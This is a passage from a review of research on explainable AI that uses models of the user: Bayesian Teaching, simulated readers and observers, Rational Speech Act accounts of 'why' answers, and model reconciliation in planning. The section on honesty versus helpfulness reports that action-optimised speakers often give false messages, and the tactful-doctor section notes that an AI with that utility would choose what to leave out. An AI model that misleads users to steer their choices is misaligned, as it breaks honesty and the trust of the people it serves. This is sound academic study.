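$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the probability that people give to the label before they see any explanation, which is where belief projection comes in. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, depends on similarity:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P))\big]$$

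Here $e^P$ is the map that people would draw to justify the label $c$. The similarity is 1 when the two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 when they have no highlighted pixels in common. $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. The likelihood's exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's willingness to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

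People in the study expected the classifier to label one photograph "toaster", but it chose "quill". To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose people give "toaster" a probability of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2 before seeing the saliency map. Suppose also that the map has a similarity of 0.2 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.7 to the one they would draw for a quill. With $\lambda = 5$, the map is about twelve times as likely under "quill", so the probability of "quill" rises from 0.2 to 0.75. Participants did shift from "toaster" to "quill" when they saw the real map.

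The experiment used 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had misclassified 59. To supply the prior, 41 people predicted ResNet-50's labels without explanations. Another 46 made the same predictions with saliency maps. In a separate drawing task, 65 people outlined the region that mattered for the true label, and 72 outlined the region that mattered for the alternative. The averaged drawings served as $e^P$.

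Without explanations, people expected the true label 73% of the time. The saliency maps raised people's accuracy at predicting the classifier's answers by about 14 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. The maps lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs. Across photographs, the formula's predicted accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy, where 1 would mean identical order.

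Part of that agreement must come from the prior, since the researchers had measured it on the same photographs. To test whether the similarity term adds anything, they made predictions for each photograph after fitting $\lambda$ on the other 88. The full formula had significantly smaller errors than the prior alone. It also did better than two less psychologically plausible versions, one that compared maps pixel by pixel and one in which greater similarity could make an explanation count for less.

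This is a much better learner model than the 2021 network, and an explainer could use it to predict when a faithful saliency map is likely to mislead. But the saliency maps in the experiment came from the earlier method, so the study shows that the formula can predict how people read explanations, not that choosing explanations with it helps them. The formula also needs new drawings from people for every photograph and label, which the researchers name as an obstacle to wider use. Both studies are early and cover only one classifier and one guessing task.

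### Readers with limited memory and time

The learner in these formulas weighs every explanation correctly and never forgets one. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents CoXAM, a model of a more limited reader. It covers two common ways of summarising an AI model's behaviour, a decision tree and a set of weights that multiply the attributes.

They first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI model would rate a wine's quality or whether it would classify a mushroom as edible. From the recordings, they identified seven reasoning strategies. When given attribute weights, for example, some students did rough arithmetic, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only which attributes pushed the prediction up or down. When asked to change one attribute to flip the prediction, some simply repeated the change they had made last time.

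CoXAM simulates a reader who chooses among these strategies. Each strategy $s$ has a value,

$$V(s) = U(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T(s)]$$

where $U$ is the chance that the strategy gives the right answer, $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the time it is expected to take, and $\gamma$ is how much the reader minds spending that time. The formula has the same shape as the rational rule, except that here the reader is the one weighing benefit against effort. A second component simulates memory. The reader recalls a weight or threshold more easily if they have used it often or recently, and otherwise may fail to recall it or retrieve the wrong one.

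Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online. Participants predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7% of the time with the decision tree in front of them and 63.9% of the time from memory. For the wine model, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9%. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. Neither format was better overall. Weights gave better predictions of the wine model from memory (72.3% against 63.9%), while the tree gave better predictions of the mushroom model, whose behaviour is less linear, when people could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%). An explainer choosing between the two would therefore need to know whether the user will still have the explanation when they need it, which the Bayesian Teaching formula doesn't represent.

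CoXAM's simulated accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with people's accuracy across 12 experimental conditions, and 0.72 for the task of flipping a prediction. The researchers had first tuned it to each participant's own answers, so these figures show that it can describe how people reason, which is easier than predicting what a new user will do. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the model describes only readers who understood the explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues offer it as a way for designers to test explanations on simulated users before recruiting real ones.

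### Demonstrations for a simulated observer

Roboticists arrived at the same method by reversing inverse reinforcement learning, which engineers use to let robots learn from people by inferring their goals from their behaviour. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, assumed that people watching a robot infer its goals in a similar way, and had the robot choose the behaviour that would help them learn the most about those goals.

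The robot was a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. It weighed distance from other cars against things like braking, turning and reaching its lane, and the observer was meant to infer the weights it used. Many situations reveal nothing about these weights. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive the same way on an empty road but differently in a tight merge. The explainer searched 21,216 traffic situations for the ones in which seeing the car's path would most increase an observer's belief in the correct weights.

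The explainer's choice of examples depends on how exact an observer it assumes. An observer who reasons exactly can discard any set of weights that would have produced even a slightly different path. One demonstration was enough for that observer, so the explainer showed only one. Real people can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of a less exact observer. They tested all six versions on 161 people, who had to pick out the car's path in new situations. The most successful version assumed that people keep any hypothesis whose path looks close to the one they saw. It led to significantly better scores than the exact version (p = 0.025), although picking the best of five before making the comparison exaggerates its advantage. Most of the other inexact models did little better than the exact one.

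These results didn't yet show that simulating an observer was better than not simulating one. When the researchers added a group who watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations, people taught by the best version did not do significantly better than this group (p = 0.23). The results pointed to a mistake in the observer model. People who saw the car use one manoeuvre and never its opposite, such as merging behind another vehicle but never in front, tended to conclude that it always drove that way. They did worse than people who had seen no examples of that situation. Huang and colleagues then made the explainer show every type of manoeuvre at least once. The best version's advantage over random demonstrations was then barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random demonstrations that covered every manoeuvre didn't significantly beat the original random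 ones, which suggests that the observer model contributed to the advantage.

A demonstration may also fail to teach a particular person what it was supposed to. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests to check for this. Their main example is a delivery robot for which each move costs 1 and crossing mud costs 3. In the first demonstration, the robot makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid some mud, so the user can infer that mud costs at least 2. The user might then expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour, so the next demonstration shows it driving through mud when the detour would take four extra moves. This shows that mud costs no more than 4. The user then predicts the robot's path in a new setting. If the prediction is wrong, the explainer revises its estimate of the user's beliefs and chooses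 another demonstration to correct the error.

Lee and colleagues compared testing and correction with a fixed series of demonstrations, with 68 people in each group. They measured regret, the reward the robot would lose by taking the path the participant predicted. Average regret was 0.24 with testing and correction and 0.42 with the fixed series, a reduction of 43%. Most of the difference came from the harder of two tasks. The two groups rated their own understanding similarly, so these ratings alone would not have shown the effect.

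The explainer used a learner model to choose demonstrations for both groups, so the comparison doesn't show what such a model adds. It doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the model either, because the group with tests also practised the skill that the final test measured. A third group took tests and saw the right answers but got no further demonstrations. Its average regret was 0.29, not significantly different from that of either other group, so practice may account for a good part of the improvement.

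All these explainers are built on the assumption that people infer a robot's costs and rewards by watching it. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) checked this by asking 25 people learning about two simulated robots to write down their reasoning. Fifteen mostly wrote about costs and rewards. The others tended to restate the task, copy earlier demonstrations or say how confident they felt. Narayan takes this as support for the assumption, and the 15 did predict the robots' behavior better than most of the others. But the other 10 people's explanations didn't reflect the kind of reasoning that the explainers simulate. The study also tried to improve the teaching by having people explain their predictions or correct a wrong demonstration, but this had no significant effect on test scores.

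### Chess concepts that a student can learn

An explainer can't ask people how they would explain something that no human knows yet. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human and so may use ideas that human players have never described. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in the program's internal activity. They represented each candidate concept as a direction in that activity and collected chess positions that expressed it strongly.

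To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers used a second neural network as a student. They trained it on AlphaZero's choices in some of the positions for a concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions for the same concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student network has the same role as the learner model in Bayesian Teaching, but the researchers trained it to see what a learner would infer from the examples, whereas the earlier studies calculated this from a formula.

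Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions for the concepts that remained, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and tried again with new positions. Their scores improved, which is encouraging because these players had little left to learn from ordinary teaching. But there were only four of them, and with no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The student network also has the same weakness as the simulated user built from ResNet-50. It is far more like AlphaZero than any human is, so the filter may keep concepts that people can't learn and discard some that they could.

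## Choosing the answer that most helps the listener

Bayesian Teaching scores an explanation by what the user comes to believe, while other researchers score it by what the user then does. They treat explaining as ordinary communication, in which a speaker predicts what the listener would believe, and therefore do, after each possible message, then chooses the message with the best outcome. In the rational rule, this means choosing a $U$ that gives beliefs the same value as the actions they lead to.

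### From message to action

Most of this work builds on the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It is a mathematical version of the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation expect each other to be cooperative. The framework starts with a *literal listener*, who believes every message and discards the possibilities it rules out. A *pragmatic speaker* chooses a message by predicting how the literal listener will react. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why the speaker chose that message instead of another.

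Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, apply the framework to answers to "why" questions. Let $a$ be the message, $w$ a possible state of the world, and $d$ something the listener could do. $R(d, w)$ is the reward for doing $d$ when $w$ is true, and $P_L(w \mid a)$ is the probability that the literal listener gives to $w$ after hearing the message. The listener does $d$ with probability

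$$\pi_L(d \mid a) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_L \sum_w P_L(w \mid a)\, R(d, w)\Big)$$

The sum is the reward the listener expects from $d$, and $\propto$ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The *rationality parameter*, $\beta_L$, sets how reliably the listener picks the option that looks best to them. When it is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always picking that option. It does not measure whether their beliefs are correct.

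If $w$ is the true state, the message has the utility

$$U_S(a, w) = \sum_d \pi_L(d \mid a)\, R(d, w)$$

The listener chooses on the basis of their beliefs, but the reward depends on the facts, which the speaker knows. The speaker then picks a message with probability

$$P_S(a \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta_S\,[\,U_S(a, w) - c(a)\,]\big)$$

where $c(a)$ is again the effort that the message requires, and $\beta_S$ is the speaker's own rationality parameter.

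One of Harding and colleagues' examples concerns a thatched house that burns down during a drought. A neighbour, who is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, asks why it happened. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone, drought alone, either one by itself, or only the two together. The last is the truth. Replacing the roof is worth 0 whatever the cause. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. With $\beta_L = 1$, the formulas give these results:

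| What the neighbour hears | His belief in the true possibility | Value he expects from keeping the roof | Chance that he replaces it | Utility of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | −0.50 | 62% | −0.38 |
| "Because of the drought" | 0.33 | −0.33 | 58% | −0.42 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 0.33 | −1.00 | 73% | −0.27 |

Both answers are true and improve his beliefs equally, since each rules out one wrong possibility. But only the answer about the roof makes him more likely to do the right thing. The answer about the drought rules out thatch as the sole cause, which makes his roof look slightly safer, so it is worse than saying nothing. If $\beta_L$ were very large, he would replace the roof whether he heard either answer or none, because keeping it always looks worse to him. The choice of message matters here only because he might act against his own best estimate.

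### Accurate beliefs or good choices

The most useful answer about the fire was also true, but a speaker who cares only about the listener's actions may do better with a false one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, designed a game that separates being truthful from being useful. A listener chooses among objects whose features are worth different numbers of points, and a speaker who knows these values can state the value of one feature, truly or falsely.

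Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, describe a version in which a tour guide helps a tourist pick a mushroom. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1. Suppose the tourist can choose a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a plain red one (0) or a striped blue one (−3). The tourist knows none of these values, expects every feature to be worth 0 on average, and believes whatever the guide says. With $\beta_L = 3$, the value that Sumers and colleagues used, four of the possible messages have these effects:

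| Message | True? | Chance of picking the best mushroom | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is worth 2" | Yes | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | Yes | 50% | 0.50 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | Yes | 91% | 0.77 |
| "Spots are worth 2" | No | 99.5% | 0.99 |

A belief-based speaker maximises $\log P_L(w \mid a)$, the log probability the listener assigns to the true state. This speaker never chooses the last message, because it makes the listener certain of something false. But the three true messages score the same, so the guide may well talk about green when no green mushroom is available. If the tourist already had a fair idea of what spots are worth, the message about green would improve their beliefs the most but would not improve their choice. An action-based speaker ignores green and exaggerates the value of spots.

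The best true message also depends on how reliably the tourist acts on what they believe. With $\beta_L = 1$, "Blue is worth −2" leads to 0.28 points on average and "Spots are worth 1" to −0.06. An erratic tourist often fails to pick the best mushroom, so warning them about the worst one helps more.

Sumers and colleagues simulated three kinds of speaker in every possible choice among three of nine objects. The first tried to give the listener accurate beliefs, and the second tried to make the listener as likely as possible to choose the best option. The third, which they call the combined speaker, tried to maximize expected reward, as in the formula for $U_S$. They also measured how well the listener would do with the same beliefs in all the other choices.

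| Speaker's aim | True messages | Points in the current choice | Points across all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best option | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Expected reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The two action-based speakers more than doubled the reward in the current choice, mostly by saying false things, but left the listener slightly worse prepared for other choices. When Sumers and colleagues had the combined speaker consider all nine objects at once, 53% of its messages were true and the listener's score across all choices rose to 0.95. With a very high $\beta_S$, it always told the truth, and the score was 1.28. So an explainer has less reason to mislead when it considers every decision the user may later face. However, the setup also favored honesty. The most useful thing to say was that green was worth 2, and the speaker couldn't exaggerate this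 because 2 was the highest value on the scale.

There are two ways to keep an action-based explainer honest. A designer can allow only true messages, as most of the models of explanation below do, or can reward honesty directly. Liu and colleagues write the second option as

$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1 - \lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

where $U_{\text{helpful}}$ is the utility $U_S$ from before, and $U_{\text{honest}}$ is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. People seem to weigh the two in a similar way. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with the game and found that participants pursued both aims, trading one off against the other by degrees. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation of a code library that reimplements the model, gives the fitted values of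 $\lambda$. Participants with no instruction to favour either aim had a $\lambda$ of 0.55 when they chose freely among 30 messages and 0.75 when they judged particular messages. Usefulness therefore counted for a lot, but not for everything.

### "Why are we going this way?"

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, tested whether people choose explanations as a pragmatic speaker would. In their scenarios, Alice is taking her friend Bob to buy a snack in a town with two shops, a bank and a cash machine. Up to four unusual things may be true: the main street is closed, Alice needs cash, one shop is shut, or the bank workers are on strike. At some point Bob asks why they are going that way. The researchers showed each of 100 people nine of 15 such scenarios and asked which of the four facts, if any, Alice should mention.

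In their model, Alice first estimates what Bob believes. His question suggests that the last turn surprised him, and his silence at earlier turns suggests that those made sense to him. Alice then scores each true message by how unsurprising it would make her current move and, with less weight, her later ones. She subtracts a penalty for length and a *social cost* for every fact Bob already knows, because telling people what they know can seem condescending. The utility depends on Bob's beliefs rather than his actions because the goal is for him to understand.

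The model's predictions of how often people would choose each fact had an $r^2$ of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit. Chandra and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see which mattered.

| Version of the model | $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |
| No social cost, but an extra layer of reasoning about the listener | 0.73 |

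People did look ahead. In one scenario, the answer to Bob's question was that Alice needed cash and the bank was closed, but people also had her mention the closed street, which would otherwise have puzzled him on the way back. They avoided redundant statements too, and the model could reproduce this only with the social cost.

Estimating Bob's individual beliefs added just 0.02. A speaker who assumed every listener was unaware of anything unusual would have matched people's choices nearly as well. That assumption is still a user model, but a designer could fix it in advance. The scenarios gave Alice only one question and a few silent turns to work from, so individual estimates might be more valuable in a longer conversation. The researchers also scored each version on the same answers they fitted it to, so all the fits look somewhat better than they would on new data.

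*Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) tested the action-based version by varying what the listener wanted and could do. Across 12 conditions, people tended to choose true explanations that pointed the listener to the best intervention, as the model predicted.

### Sparing a patient regret

An explanation can also hurt the listener, for example by causing regret. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) extended the model of Alice and Bob to include this effect. Participants played a doctor whose patient asks what caused their disease. The possible causes were a virus, which the patient could not have avoided, and heavy drinking in youth. Only the doctor knew whether the patient had the virus and whether the drinking had been heavy enough to matter. Some patients were at peace with their past choices, and others often wondered whether drinking had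 been the greatest mistake of their lives. The patients had a few days to live and had given up alcohol long before, so the answer couldn't affect any future decision.

The model scores a message by what the patient would believe after hearing it:

$$V(a) = \alpha_1 P(\text{ill} \mid a) + \alpha_2 P(\text{true causes} \mid a) - \alpha_3 P(\text{ill} \mid \text{had not drunk}, a)$$

The first term rewards making the illness unsurprising, and the second rewards a correct view of what caused it. The third penalizes regret, which is worst when the patient concludes that they would have stayed healthy if they had not drunk. The doctor therefore gains by making illness seem likely whether or not the patient drank.

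The formula printed in Collins and colleagues' paper would do the opposite, because it subtracts the probability of illness without drinking. Their description and results make sense only if the formula subtracts the probability of having stayed healthy instead.

Collins and colleagues recruited 125 people and excluded 25 who failed a comprehension quiz. Afterwards, about half of the participants said they had taken the patient's temperament into account. The researchers call this group tactful and the rest candid. Tactful participants told patients about both factors 57% of the time, compared with 84% for candid participants. When an insecure heavy drinker also had the virus, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus.

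With the regret term, the model's $r^2$ was 0.87 for the tactful group and 0.97 for the candid group. The table compares versions of the model with and without regret, using averages over repeated samples of 80% of the data. It also includes results from a second experiment with 120 people, in which milk replaced alcohol.

| Group | With regret | Without regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tactful, alcohol | 0.84 | 0.58 |
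| Candid, alcohol | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tactful, milk | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Candid, milk | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The term matters a great deal for tactful participants in the alcohol experiment and much less in the milk one, where the ranges around the two figures overlap. Collins and colleagues had expected people to worry less about regret over milk. The researchers defined the tactful group by its members' own statements that they had considered temperament, so the contrast between the groups mainly confirms that those people did what they said.

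The tactful answer is true but can mislead. A patient who hears only about the virus may conclude that drinking had nothing to do with the illness. Tactful participants apparently accepted this risk, since the fitted weight on the listener having a correct view of the causes was 2.75 for them and 6.66 for the candid group. An AI system with the same utility would use its model of the user to decide what to leave out.

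### Directions that a simulated reader can follow

The listeners in these two studies were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the chosen explanations worked. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) had real people act on explanations. They first asked 50 people to write directions to a hidden treasure on each of 24 maps, for a partner who could see only their immediate surroundings. The resulting 1,200 explanations covered how to do something rather than why something happened.

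To rank the explanations, Zhou and colleagues simulated the partner. A language model translated each explanation into a rough program, which listed moves to make and areas to head for. A planning agent with the partner's limited view then followed the program and triggered a new translation whenever it got stuck. An explanation scored well if the agent usually found the treasure, took a short path and seldom needed a new translation. On one map, a vague instruction to head for the top right ranked low, a list of key presses ranked in the middle, and directions that used walls and wooden boxes as landmarks ranked high.

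The researchers chose a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map and tested them on new participants. Fifty people rated how helpful the explanations were, and each increase in quality level raised the rating by about 18 points out of 100. Another 150 people searched for the treasure with an explanation, and 50 searched without one. Having any explanation shortened the path by 7.7 steps on average, and each increase in quality level shortened it by a further 3.7 steps. Ranking explanations by their effect on a simulated listener can therefore identify explanations that help real listeners more.

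The simulation also predicted the ratings far better than either word count or a simpler agent that chose each move directly from the text. This comparison favours the simulation, because the researchers had used its scores to pick explanations that differed widely in quality. They didn't test the simulation against a rule that ignores the listener but is more sensible than counting words.

The simulated partner's results sometimes differed from people's ratings. It often failed with 15 explanations that people rated highly. These were about twice as long as the 19 that suited the partner but not people, and 60% of them gave exact numbers of steps, compared with 16% of the 19. People saw them as careful directions, but one misplaced step could make the partner fail completely. Zhou and colleagues also used the same simulated partner for everyone, so their results support modelling listeners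 in general but do not show whether modelling each one separately helps.

### Good explanations as useful communication

Philosophers have long listed the virtues of a good explanation: it tells people something new, leaves out what is redundant, and so on. Harding and colleagues argue that most of these virtues follow from usefulness. They add only one assumption that is specific to explanation, which is that "because" introduces a cause. Among the causes that a speaker could cite, the best is the one that most improves the listener's expected reward:

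$$\text{Goodness}(a, w) = \sum_d \pi(d \mid a)\, R(d, w) - \sum_d \pi_0(d)\, R(d, w)$$

Here $\pi$ describes what a pragmatic listener would do after the explanation, and $\pi_0$ describes what they would do without it. A negative result means the speaker should have said nothing.

Preferring new information is a simple case of choosing the most helpful answer. Suppose the neighbour is also considering a move to a wetter area and already knows that the drought helped cause the fire. Mentioning the drought then won't help with either decision, but mentioning the roof will still help with one. Gärdenfors's definition excludes known facts from the start, whereas this approach usually passes over them because they don't help the listener.

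Telling listeners something they already know can sometimes help them. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason but wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday. Their friend Alice has time to name only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late." A literal listener would learn nothing from this, but a pragmatic listener would reason that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob now knows what to apologise for. The loan example at the start of this report assumed a literal listener, who gains nothing from hearing about a factor they already counted. A pragmatic applicant who hears only "income" might conclude that nothing unexpected counted against them. That would be wrong, because time at address also mattered, so naming only income could mislead the applicant as well as waste their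 time.

The account also explains a less obvious pattern. When an event needs two causes together, people tend to cite the unusual one, and when either would have been enough, they tend to cite the usual one. To derive this, Harding and colleagues imagine that the listener plays a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change and scores a point in every situation where changing it would change the outcome, with common situations counting for more. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 60% of the time. The expected scores are then:

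| Factor to change | Fire needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof (unusual) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Drought (usual) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If a fire needs both causes, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, which is often. If either cause is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought. A helpful speaker therefore names the roof when both causes are needed and the drought when either is enough. Harding and colleagues cite several experiments in which people chose this way. Collins and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of disease in their study, but they suspect participants hadn't fully understood how the causes combined.

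### Questions with no decision in view

People also ask "why" when they have nothing to decide. Chandra and colleagues give the example of asking why the sky is blue. If a good explanation is one that improves the listener's actions, it is hard to see why one answer to this question would be better than another. Harding and colleagues accept that most "why" questions don't serve a particular choice, and point out that someone who had a choice to make could ask for a recommendation instead.

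They reply that the decision can be very abstract. If a speaker can think of several decisions the listener might face, the speaker can weight each by its probability. Otherwise, the speaker can use the manipulation game as a stand-in, assuming that someone who asks about an event wants to be able to influence events of that kind. For science, they suggest treating the whole research community as the listener. In their view, a person working alone to find an explanation is trying to become able to answer the same question from a hypothetical listener with similar goals.

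This reply would be empty if it let people invent a decision to justify any explanation. The manipulation game avoids that problem because it makes definite predictions about which cause people will name. The reply is less convincing for things that nobody can influence, such as the colour of the sky, which a person may want to understand without caring about control.

The experiments also suggest that people value accurate beliefs for their own sake. In the mushroom game, participants valued truth beyond its usefulness. In Collins and colleagues' study, the dying patients had no decisions left to make, yet candid participants usually told them about both factors. When the researchers removed the reward for correct beliefs about the causes, the model's fit for this group fell from 0.96 to 0.53. Harding and colleagues could reply that a patient who asks what would have happened without the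 drinking is still playing a manipulation game about the past. But a reward for true beliefs describes these choices more simply.

Suppose a refused loan applicant doesn't plan to reapply or appeal, and only wants to know what happened. If the bank's AI system rates answers only by how much they improve the applicant's next decision, every answer has the same utility, and saying nothing is best because reading an answer takes effort. The system would answer only if its designer had also assigned some value to understanding, or had included decisions that the applicant isn't yet considering.

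## Explaining the difference between the system's model and the user's

A robot's plan may depend on hundreds of facts about a building, its own abilities and the resources each action uses, and the person watching can be wrong about any of them. Researchers in automated planning therefore have the system compare its own model of the task with an estimate of the user's, and mention only the differences that make its plan look wrong to the user. Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 and called it *model reconciliation*.

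### When a plan looks wrong

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a planning model as a list of facts. The list covers what is true at the start, what the goal is, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Let $M_S$ be the system's model and $M_U$ its estimate of the user's. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in that model. The system's plan is the cheapest in $M_S$, but in $M_U$ it may be impossible or needlessly expensive. An explanation is a set of corrections $E$ such that

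$$C(\pi, M_U + E) = C^*(M_U + E)$$

Here $M_U + E$ is the user's model after the corrections, each of which adds or removes one fact to match $M_S$. When the condition holds, the user can't think of a better plan, so the explanation answers every foil at once. If the user names a particular foil, the system only has to make its plan look at least as good as that one, which may take fewer corrections.

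The simplest explanation is the *complete patch*, which corrects every difference between the user's model and the system's. It always works because the two models then match, but it can be very long. The *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look optimal to the user. It follows from a version of the rational rule with a utility of 1 if the plan looks optimal and 0 if it doesn't, and the same small penalty for each correction. The listener model assumes that users accept each correction and then work out the best plan without mistakes, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

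### Searching for the smallest correction

Their usual example is a rescue robot in a damaged building, whose commander has only the old floor plan. Suppose the robot takes the west corridor, which gets it to its goal in 5 minutes. Its map differs from the commander's in three places:

- The west corridor is open, but the commander thinks it is blocked.
- The east corridor is blocked, but the commander thinks it is clear and would take 7 minutes.
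- A storeroom door is unlocked, but the commander thinks it is locked. The storeroom isn't on any route to the goal.

The robot and the commander also know about a passage full of rubble, which the robot could clear and drive through in 12 minutes. The search first tries the commander's model without corrections, then with single corrections, then with pairs.

| Correction | Route the commander would then expect | Does the robot's plan look best? |
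|---|---|---|
| None | East corridor, 7 minutes | No |
| The storeroom is unlocked | East corridor, 7 minutes | No |
| The east corridor is blocked | Rubble passage, 12 minutes | No |
| The west corridor is open | West corridor, 5 minutes | Yes |

The search stops at the last row, so the robot mentions only the west corridor. The commander still has two false beliefs, but neither makes the plan look wrong. If the east corridor took 4 minutes instead of 7, the commander would still prefer it after this correction, and the robot would also have to mention that the east corridor is blocked. A *plan patch*, which corrects only facts about the actions in the plan, would fail in that case because the remaining mistake is about a corridor the robot doesn't use.

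The number of possible sets of corrections grows from eight with three differences to more than a million with 20, and checking each set means finding the best plan in a new model. The search can save time by first trying corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the best plan in the user's current model, so it would try the storeroom correction last. It can also replace the full check with quicker ones, such as whether the robot's plan now works and the user's expected plan no longer does, but then another plan may still look better to the user than the robot's after the explanation.

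### Explanations that later facts cannot overturn

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns something else that is true. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees no reason for the tucking.

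The minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the user thinks tucking the arm leaves the torso up and expects a separate step to lower it. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections after which the plan looks optimal no matter what else the user learns about the system's model.

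The search for this explanation starts from the robot's own model and looks for the largest set of corrections that the robot can safely leave out. If Fetch leaves out the fact that driving requires a tucked arm, tucking still makes sense as a way to lower the torso, provided that it costs no more than lowering the torso directly. Fetch can also safely leave out the fact that driving requires a lowered torso. It can't leave out the fact that tucking lowers the torso, so the search can skip every larger set that includes this correction. Leaving out both requirements fails because the user again sees no reason to tuck. Fetch can therefore leave out only one requirement and has to give two corrections, compared with one for the minimally complete explanation and three for the complete patch.

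The second correction is worthwhile if the user will keep working with the robot, but probably a waste of time in a single encounter. The rescue example doesn't require this choice, because the west corridor would still look best if the commander later learned about the east corridor and the storeroom.

Correcting every difference can be unpleasant for the user. *MIRROR* (2022) tested two versions of an assistant that gives people spoken and visual messages. The first tried to make the user's beliefs match its own, and the second communicated only when this would help with the task enough to justify the interruption. The first communicated more than five times as much as the second without significantly improving performance. Of 21 participants, 14 were more comfortable with the second, and 18 would have preferred it for a drive of over an hour.

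### Whether people give and accept such explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two early studies with a simulated rescue robot (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2018). In the first, participants played the robot. They saw the real map, a planned route and a teammate's outdated map, which they corrected to convince the teammate that the route was the best one. Each participant explained 12 plans. The 12 people with no further instructions mostly gave complete patches, perhaps because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit. Another 10 people were asked to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

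People can find the minimal set of corrections, but they don't necessarily choose it unless asked to be brief. Participants were also more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many wrote comments, some of which compared the cost of the route with the cost of an alternative. Under the formal definition, the listener has to make that comparison.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation was a complete patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. People who asked for explanations judged correctly in the great majority of cases, and most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

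These results show that people can use corrections to a map, which is a particularly easy model to correct. The robot also knew exactly what each participant's map contained. No group judged the plans without access to explanations, and Chakraborti and colleagues report no statistical comparison between the three types, so the study doesn't show that choosing the minimal set helped.

A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. In some rounds, participants saw a plan that was optimal on their own map, or a compromise between that plan and the robot's best one.

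| Plan | Average cost | Average number of corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
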